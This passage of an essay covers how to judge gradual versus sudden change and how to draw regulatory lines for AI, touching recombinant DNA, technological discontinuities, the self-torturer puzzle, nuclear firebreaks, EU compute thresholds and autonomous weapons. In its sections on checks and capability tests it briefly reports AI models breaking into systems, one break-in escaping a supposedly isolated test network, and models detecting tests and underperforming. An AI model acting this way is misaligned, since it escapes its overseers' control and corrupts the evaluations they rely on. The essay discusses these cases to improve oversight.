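That record could mean that the experiments were harmless or that the precautions worked. Two pieces of evidence favour the first explanation for ordinary experiments. In 1979 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published a direct test in which they put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Hardly any mice became infected. The government also relaxed the rules from 1979 onwards, while the number of experiments grew enormously. If the precautions had been preventing serious harm, accidents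 should have followed.

The number of experiments matters. If each one had a 1 percent chance of causing an outbreak, 300 experiments would still have about a 5 percent chance of causing none. After 300,000 without an outbreak, the same reasoning rules out a risk much above 1 in 100,000 per experiment, at least for experiments like those already done. Biologists in 1975 had a far shorter record, so their caution was reasonable even if the danger turned out to be small.

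Gene splicing was sometimes dangerous, however. In 2001 Australian researchers reported adding one mouse gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed most of the mice, including many that had been vaccinated. The safe record of ordinary gene splicing was a poor guide to that experiment, because the researchers had changed how the virus interacts with the immune system.

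### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked more systematically for sudden jumps in the history of technology. For measures such as the height of the tallest building, it worked out how fast the record had been improving and how many years ahead of that trend each new record came.

In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine scores 800. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the machine is 95 years ahead of schedule. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new figure to be clearly outside it.

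Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb. Some famous inventions caused no apparent jump. Penicillin, for example, did not produce one in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast.

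These figures do not come from a representative sample of technologies. AI Impacts (2019) explains that about ninety suggestions came from sources such as a Facebook question, a cash reward for good examples and an image search for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers therefore treat the share of trends with a large, robust jump, 32 percent, as roughly an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey of 50 technologies that found 12 big jumps, but that number depended on similar judgements about what counts as big.

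The result also depends on the curve a trend is expected to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing by a fixed percentage, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a curve that steepens towards infinity. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the second curve fits the earlier warships better. Ship sizes couldn't have followed that curve for long, though, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

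Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the study. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

However, the same study found no clear progress on cost. Once the factories existed, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for the equivalent of a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths. A general who tracked only the cost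 of explosives in 1945 would have briefly missed how much nuclear weapons had changed warfare.

The leap in explosive power from nuclear weapons came from the far greater energy in atomic nuclei than in chemical bonds. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, shows that this leap was separate from the sudden start of a chain reaction when a pile reaches its critical size. Nothing like the gap between nuclear and chemical energy is known to separate one AI system from the next. People who compare self-improving AI to a chain reaction are talking about the pile, so the leap in explosive power doesn't strengthen their argument.

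Some jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for 16 years before 1919, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so was roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who followed aeroplanes as well as ocean-crossing records could have predicted this jump, which would have astonished anyone who followed only the records.

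The study counts jumps in performance, which do not always bring new dangers. The tallest pyramid and the longest bridge, for example, posed no new threat. Serious harm can also come from steady growth, as it did with CFCs and trawlers.

### Memorable cases and hindsight

People tend to remember the gradual changes that ended dramatically. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 gradual changes led to a new danger. If historians write about half of those 50 and one in a hundred of the rest, readers will hear of 25 changes that led to danger and about 10 that did not. They could easily conclude that gradual change leads to danger over 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent.

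Four of the six cases described here led to something new, but that proportion can't be used to estimate how often gradual changes do so. An estimate would require listing gradual changes before knowing how they ended and then following all of them. The AI Impacts researchers came closer than most by examining trends that turned out to be smooth, but they too started from examples that people had suggested because they looked abrupt.

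Knowing the outcome also makes a threshold look obvious. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how the war ended thought that outcome had been more likely than people who weren't told did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. In 1986, the fishermen's complaints were one of several conflicting signs about the cod, and fishermen had also complained in years when the fish came back. Those complaints look like a clear warning now that we know what happened.

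Hindsight affects reassuring stories as well. Berg and his colleagues could not have known in 1974 that ordinary gene splicing was safe, and few economists predicted that cheaper bank branches would create jobs for tellers, though both now seem obvious.

### What can be checked in advance

The cases can't provide odds for AI, but they do suggest what to measure. Fermi's group tracked a number that fell steadily to zero as the threshold approached. Testers can track rough equivalents for AI, such as how much human help an agent needs to finish a hacking attack and how much of the work in AI research still requires people. But Fermi knew from theory which quantity to plot and what zero would mean, and nobody has such a theory for AI. The amount of help could level off just above zero, or one last obstacle could hold up an agent that needs help with nothing else.

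Anyone who relies on a safety indicator can check whether it would change if things went wrong. The trawlers' catch rates would not have changed, and NASA's software set aside the readings that mattered most. AI companies can test their monitoring by planting known examples of misbehaviour and counting how many it finds. They should also compare the monitoring results with independent evidence, since Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models missed one that staff later found by other means.

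People can also ask, before anything goes wrong, how long the harm would last after they stopped causing it. Chemists knew in 1974 that the harm from CFCs would last for decades after emissions stopped. An AI company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one it has published for anyone to download. That is a reason to be more cautious about publishing, however gradual the progress has been.

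The history of tellers and horses suggests two questions about jobs. The first is whether demand grows faster than the labour needed per unit of output falls. For tellers, the two nearly balanced. The second is what work remains for humans and whether any technology in development could do it. A horse breeder in 1910 would have found no reason to worry in employment figures, but might have found one in a tractor trial.

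Finally, biologists used mice in a sealed laboratory to test whether their worst fears were justified. AI developers can similarly test whether a model misbehaves when given the chance on an isolated network. The break-in at Hugging Face began in such a test, so developers need to check that the network is isolated before they rely on it.

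## Drawing lines for AI rules on a continuum

Tracking a danger, as Fermi's group did, is of little use unless somebody has decided at what reading to stop. AI rules often tie that decision to a quantity that varies continuously, such as the computing power used to train a model. Critics can then object that any particular level is arbitrary:

1. Wherever a rule draws its line, some system just above it will be almost identical to one just below.
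2. Treating almost identical systems differently is arbitrary.
3. Governments should not make arbitrary rules.
4. Therefore governments should not draw such lines.

The argument uses "arbitrary" in two ways. Premise 2 is true if the word means that nothing favours the exact position of the line over the positions next to it. Premise 3 is plausible only if it means there is no good reason to have the line at all. Nothing makes 30 miles per hour a better speed limit for a town than 29 or 31, but there is good reason to have a limit, because a pedestrian hit at 40 is much more likely to die than one hit at 20.

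The voting age is similar. Austrians can vote at 16 and people in most other countries at 18, while before 1971 most Americans had to wait until 21. None of these ages is uniquely right. But without an age limit, a country would have to let toddlers vote or have officials judge each person's competence. Literacy tests were supposed to judge competence, but officials in the American South used them to keep Black citizens from voting. An age limit is much harder to abuse, though it is unfair to some well-informed 15-year-olds.

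Refusing to draw a line is also a choice about where rules should apply. A town without a speed limit in effect allows any speed, which is harder to defend than a limit of 30.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but settings far apart feel different, and the highest are excruciating. Once a week he can try all the settings. He then returns to his current one and decides whether to move up by one. He receives $10,000 if he does, but he can never move back down.

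Each week, moving up seems sensible, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. But if he always accepts, he will end up with $10 million and so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn as saying that "most of us are like him in one way or another".

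Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then stick to it. To choose one, he can compare settings that are far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 100 and 200, since his preferences among those need not be circular.

Suppose he plans to stop at 200. When he gets there, 201 feels no worse and pays another $10,000. On a common view of rationality, people should not turn down something they prefer, all things considered. He could stop at 201 as easily as at 200, so sticking to the plan looks like mere stubbornness.

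One reply is that he has learned nothing new. He knew when he made the plan that 201 would feel like 200 and pay $10,000 more. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers approaching the puzzle by asking when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Plausibly, one needs a reason that one did not take into account when planning. He will get the same offer at 201 and 202. If it is a good enough reason to leave 200, he will need some other reason to stop later, and he has none that he didn't already have at 200.

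In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that moving up always satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that it can still be the wrong thing to do because it fails some further requirement.

Parfit's view that pain can get worse imperceptibly suggests a third reply, that beyond some point each step does leave the man slightly worse off. Suppose each payment adds one point to his well-being, and the pain at setting *n* subtracts *n*²/500 points.

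| Stops at | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 300 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

The best setting is 250, but going on to 251 lowers his total by only 0.002 points. Any stopping point from 200 to 300 gives him at least 96 percent of the best total, so the exact choice hardly matters. If he has no stopping point, he loses more than a thousand points.

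### Why conspicuous lines hold

A stopping point is easier to keep if it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had been unable to agree on a place or time. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would have worked just as well, but each person expected the other to think of this one.

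In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) used similar ideas to explain why nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By about 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Judged by damage, these small weapons belonged with ordinary explosives, and some military planners thought the nuclear taboo should not cover them. In 1953 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to break it down.

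Schelling thought the nuclear taboo worked because it made no exception for small weapons. If countries accepted nuclear weapons of up to one kiloton, a 1.1-kiloton weapon would seem hardly different, and there would be no natural place to stop. The rule "no nuclear weapons" avoids this problem because even the smallest one plainly breaks it. For the same reason, American arms controllers opposed the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings. They feared that its milder effects would tempt generals to use it and so blur what they called the firebreak between nuclear and conventional war.

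Enemies can also keep to conspicuous lines without signing an agreement. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft from Manchuria kept to this by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The landings made no military difference, but they kept both sides within a rule that each could recognise.

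Other factors besides the taboo could also explain the long absence of nuclear war. Fear of retaliation restrained the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, and Schelling allowed that luck may have helped. But fear of retaliation explains less well why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan, which had no nuclear weapons. Schelling also warned that someone who dislikes such a line can weaken it by crossing it when little is at stake.

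### Computing power in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The company must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains that these rules applied from August 2025 but gave companies another year to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

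The rules use computing power as a proxy for ability, which is harder to measure. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, multiplied by the number of tokens of text it reads. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the line. If it reads 17 trillion, it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The two models would be almost equally capable. But a company can calculate the number of operations before training starts, while it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

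The line becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a company can match the original 10²⁵-operation model with an eighth of the computing and stay well below the line. As the leading companies use more computing, models far behind the best also end up above the line.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. The Act defines the abilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. But if models with a given level of ability can help someone attack a power station, they can still do so after better models come out, unless defences improve too, and that is a reason to lower the threshold.

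Political pressure so far has been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports revising it, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

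Companies can also avoid a known line by stopping just short of it. In France, where many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49. An AI company could stay under a limit on training computing by training a small model on text that a large one has written, although the Act tries to prevent this by counting the computing used to produce that text. Computing used after training is harder to deal with, because a model can solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before it answers, without adding to its training total.

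The Act has ways to correct some of these errors. A company can argue that its model is not dangerous despite being above the line, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below it.

### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Capability thresholds are meant to measure danger more directly. In their safety frameworks, the leading AI companies describe things a model might be able to do, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that can do them. The threshold is a proxy for the harm people would do with the model, which also depends on who uses it and what else they need to cause harm.

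Companies have often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The problem persists, as METR thinks Anthropic's July 2026 models may have passed an early warning threshold for automated research.

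The result is sometimes clear. OpenAI gave both Astra models its most serious rating for hacking, "Critical", and the AI Security Institute judged that both models' success on the Zero Energy network supported that decision.

Tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may answer exam questions about viruses very well and still be little help to someone with no laboratory skills, in which case the company restricts it unnecessarily. Testers can also miss an ability because they gave the model too little time or poor tools, or because the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

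These thresholds are especially easy to game because the same company usually writes them, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Days before it announced the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to guard against. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready.

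A company in this position resembles the self-torturer, with commercial rivalry as the incentive instead of $10,000. Each exception may look reasonable, so it helps to ask whether the reason for it is new. Companies could foresee when they wrote their frameworks that rivals would press ahead, so competition is a poor reason to abandon a commitment later. A better reason to rewrite a commitment is the difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold, because companies learned how hard this was only by trying.

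### Milestones to replace AGI

Some thresholds are hard to apply because their terms are too vague to test. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that "AGI" now has this problem, and compares the term to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but not from inside. The differences between definitions of AGI hardly mattered when AI was nowhere near meeting any of them, but they matter now that systems meet some and not others.

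Toner suggests that anyone who expects AGI to change the world should name a specific milestone and explain why it matters:

- AI research that needs no people, which could lead to very rapid progress.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive, permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise matters morally, which should change how people treat it.

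These milestones have borderline cases too, such as a company that has automated all its research except for one weekly meeting. But because each milestone comes with a reason, people can work out which borderline cases matter. The company has kept an important safeguard if the people at that meeting can and do stop bad projects, but not if they approve everything.

The milestones are better for describing what to worry about than for triggering a rule. A law that took effect once AI no longer needed people would come too late, because by then the AI might be able to ignore it.

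### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

Governments have not yet settled what rules should apply to autonomous weapons. *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a spectrum that runs from remotely controlled weapons to fully autonomous ones. Countries have long disagreed about which part of it a rule should cover. The Congressional Research Service (2021) noted that Britain reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for systems capable of human-level cognition. That definition would exclude a drone that could choose which people to attack but lacked human-level cognition.

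In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers weapons and other components that can together identify, select and attack a target with fatal results, without a human operator intervening. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), added that a weapon can still count if a person has set the parameters of its targets. For example, a drone ordered to attack any tank in a valley could count, because the person who gave the order has not chosen a particular tank.

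Human intervention is an imperfect proxy for judgement about whether a target is lawful, and for having someone to hold responsible if it is not. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which may be too little to notice a mistake. An army could exploit a rule that requires human intervention by adding an approval button that nobody has time to use properly.

The description may also cover too much. Warships use automatic guns against incoming missiles because people react too slowly, and some of these guns could also hit a crewed aircraft. EJIL: Talk! adds that the word "capable" could cover sensors that are not weapons but may feed information to one. But the word also makes the rule harder to evade, because a weapon that can work alone counts even if its owner promises to keep a person involved.

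Some governments want to decide for themselves how much control is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that people must control such weapons but said each state should choose the form of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said references to control should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

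Turkey's point is reasonable, since nobody steers a missile by hand all the way to its target. But control can come in degrees without every degree being enough. A machine that hunts people for a week with nobody watching is clearly under too little control, even if experts can't say exactly how many hours would be acceptable.

The countries that met in Geneva in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that decisions required consensus and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the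 Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Schelling's reasoning suggests looking for a line that does not depend on the amount of autonomy. Campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The rule "no machine may choose a person to kill" is easier to remember and harder to stretch than a rule requiring a certain level of human control. But it would be harder to enforce than the nuclear taboo, because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, while a strike that a person approved looks the same from the outside as one that a machine chose.

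### Standards, graded duties and safety margins

Legislators can also leave out the number and set a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Montana did roughly this for daytime driving from late 1995. In 1998, the state's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles per hour, because the law was too vague to tell drivers what it forbade. Montana went back to numerical limits in 1999.

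A standard handles unusual cases better than a precise rule, and nobody can evade it by stopping just short of a number. But people are less sure what the law requires, and officials have more room to favour their friends. AI rules can combine the two. A precise threshold based on computing power can determine when a company has to report a model, and experts can then use a broader standard to decide what the model needs. The AI Act's presumption works partly this way.

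Graded duties make any one line matter less. Suppose a company had to register a model at 10²⁵ operations, test it thoroughly at 10²⁶ and pay for an outside review at 10²⁷. Crossing each line would cost less than taking on all three duties at once, so companies would have less reason to stop just below it. But lobbyists would have three numbers to argue about, and small changes to each might attract little attention.

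A safety margin sets the line well below the dangerous level. Suppose a company tests its models every six months, and an ability it is worried about doubles every four months. Between tests the ability can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the company has to act when a test shows 35 percent of the dangerous level. If its tests might show only half of what a model can do, it has to act at about 18 percent. Google DeepMind's framework includes such a margin, with tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. The drawback is that some harmless models will face restrictions.

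The calculation can't determine which level is dangerous. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about what counts as safe. Someone has to decide, for instance, how many honest biologists a company may turn away to stop one dangerous user, and more precise tests won't settle that. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to deliberate with the people their systems affect, and to treat dissent as a sign that a system's design may need to change.

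Decisions about where to draw these lines are partly political, but deliberation has no natural stopping point either. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years when Austria told the September meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

One compromise is to debate where a line should go, then fix it until a scheduled review. The EU could review its computing threshold every year, for example. Objections raised between reviews would count as evidence at the next one, and a company could not get the line moved just before its model crossed it. An emergency exception might be sensible if new evidence showed that the line was dangerously high, since waiting for the review could cause irreversible harm.
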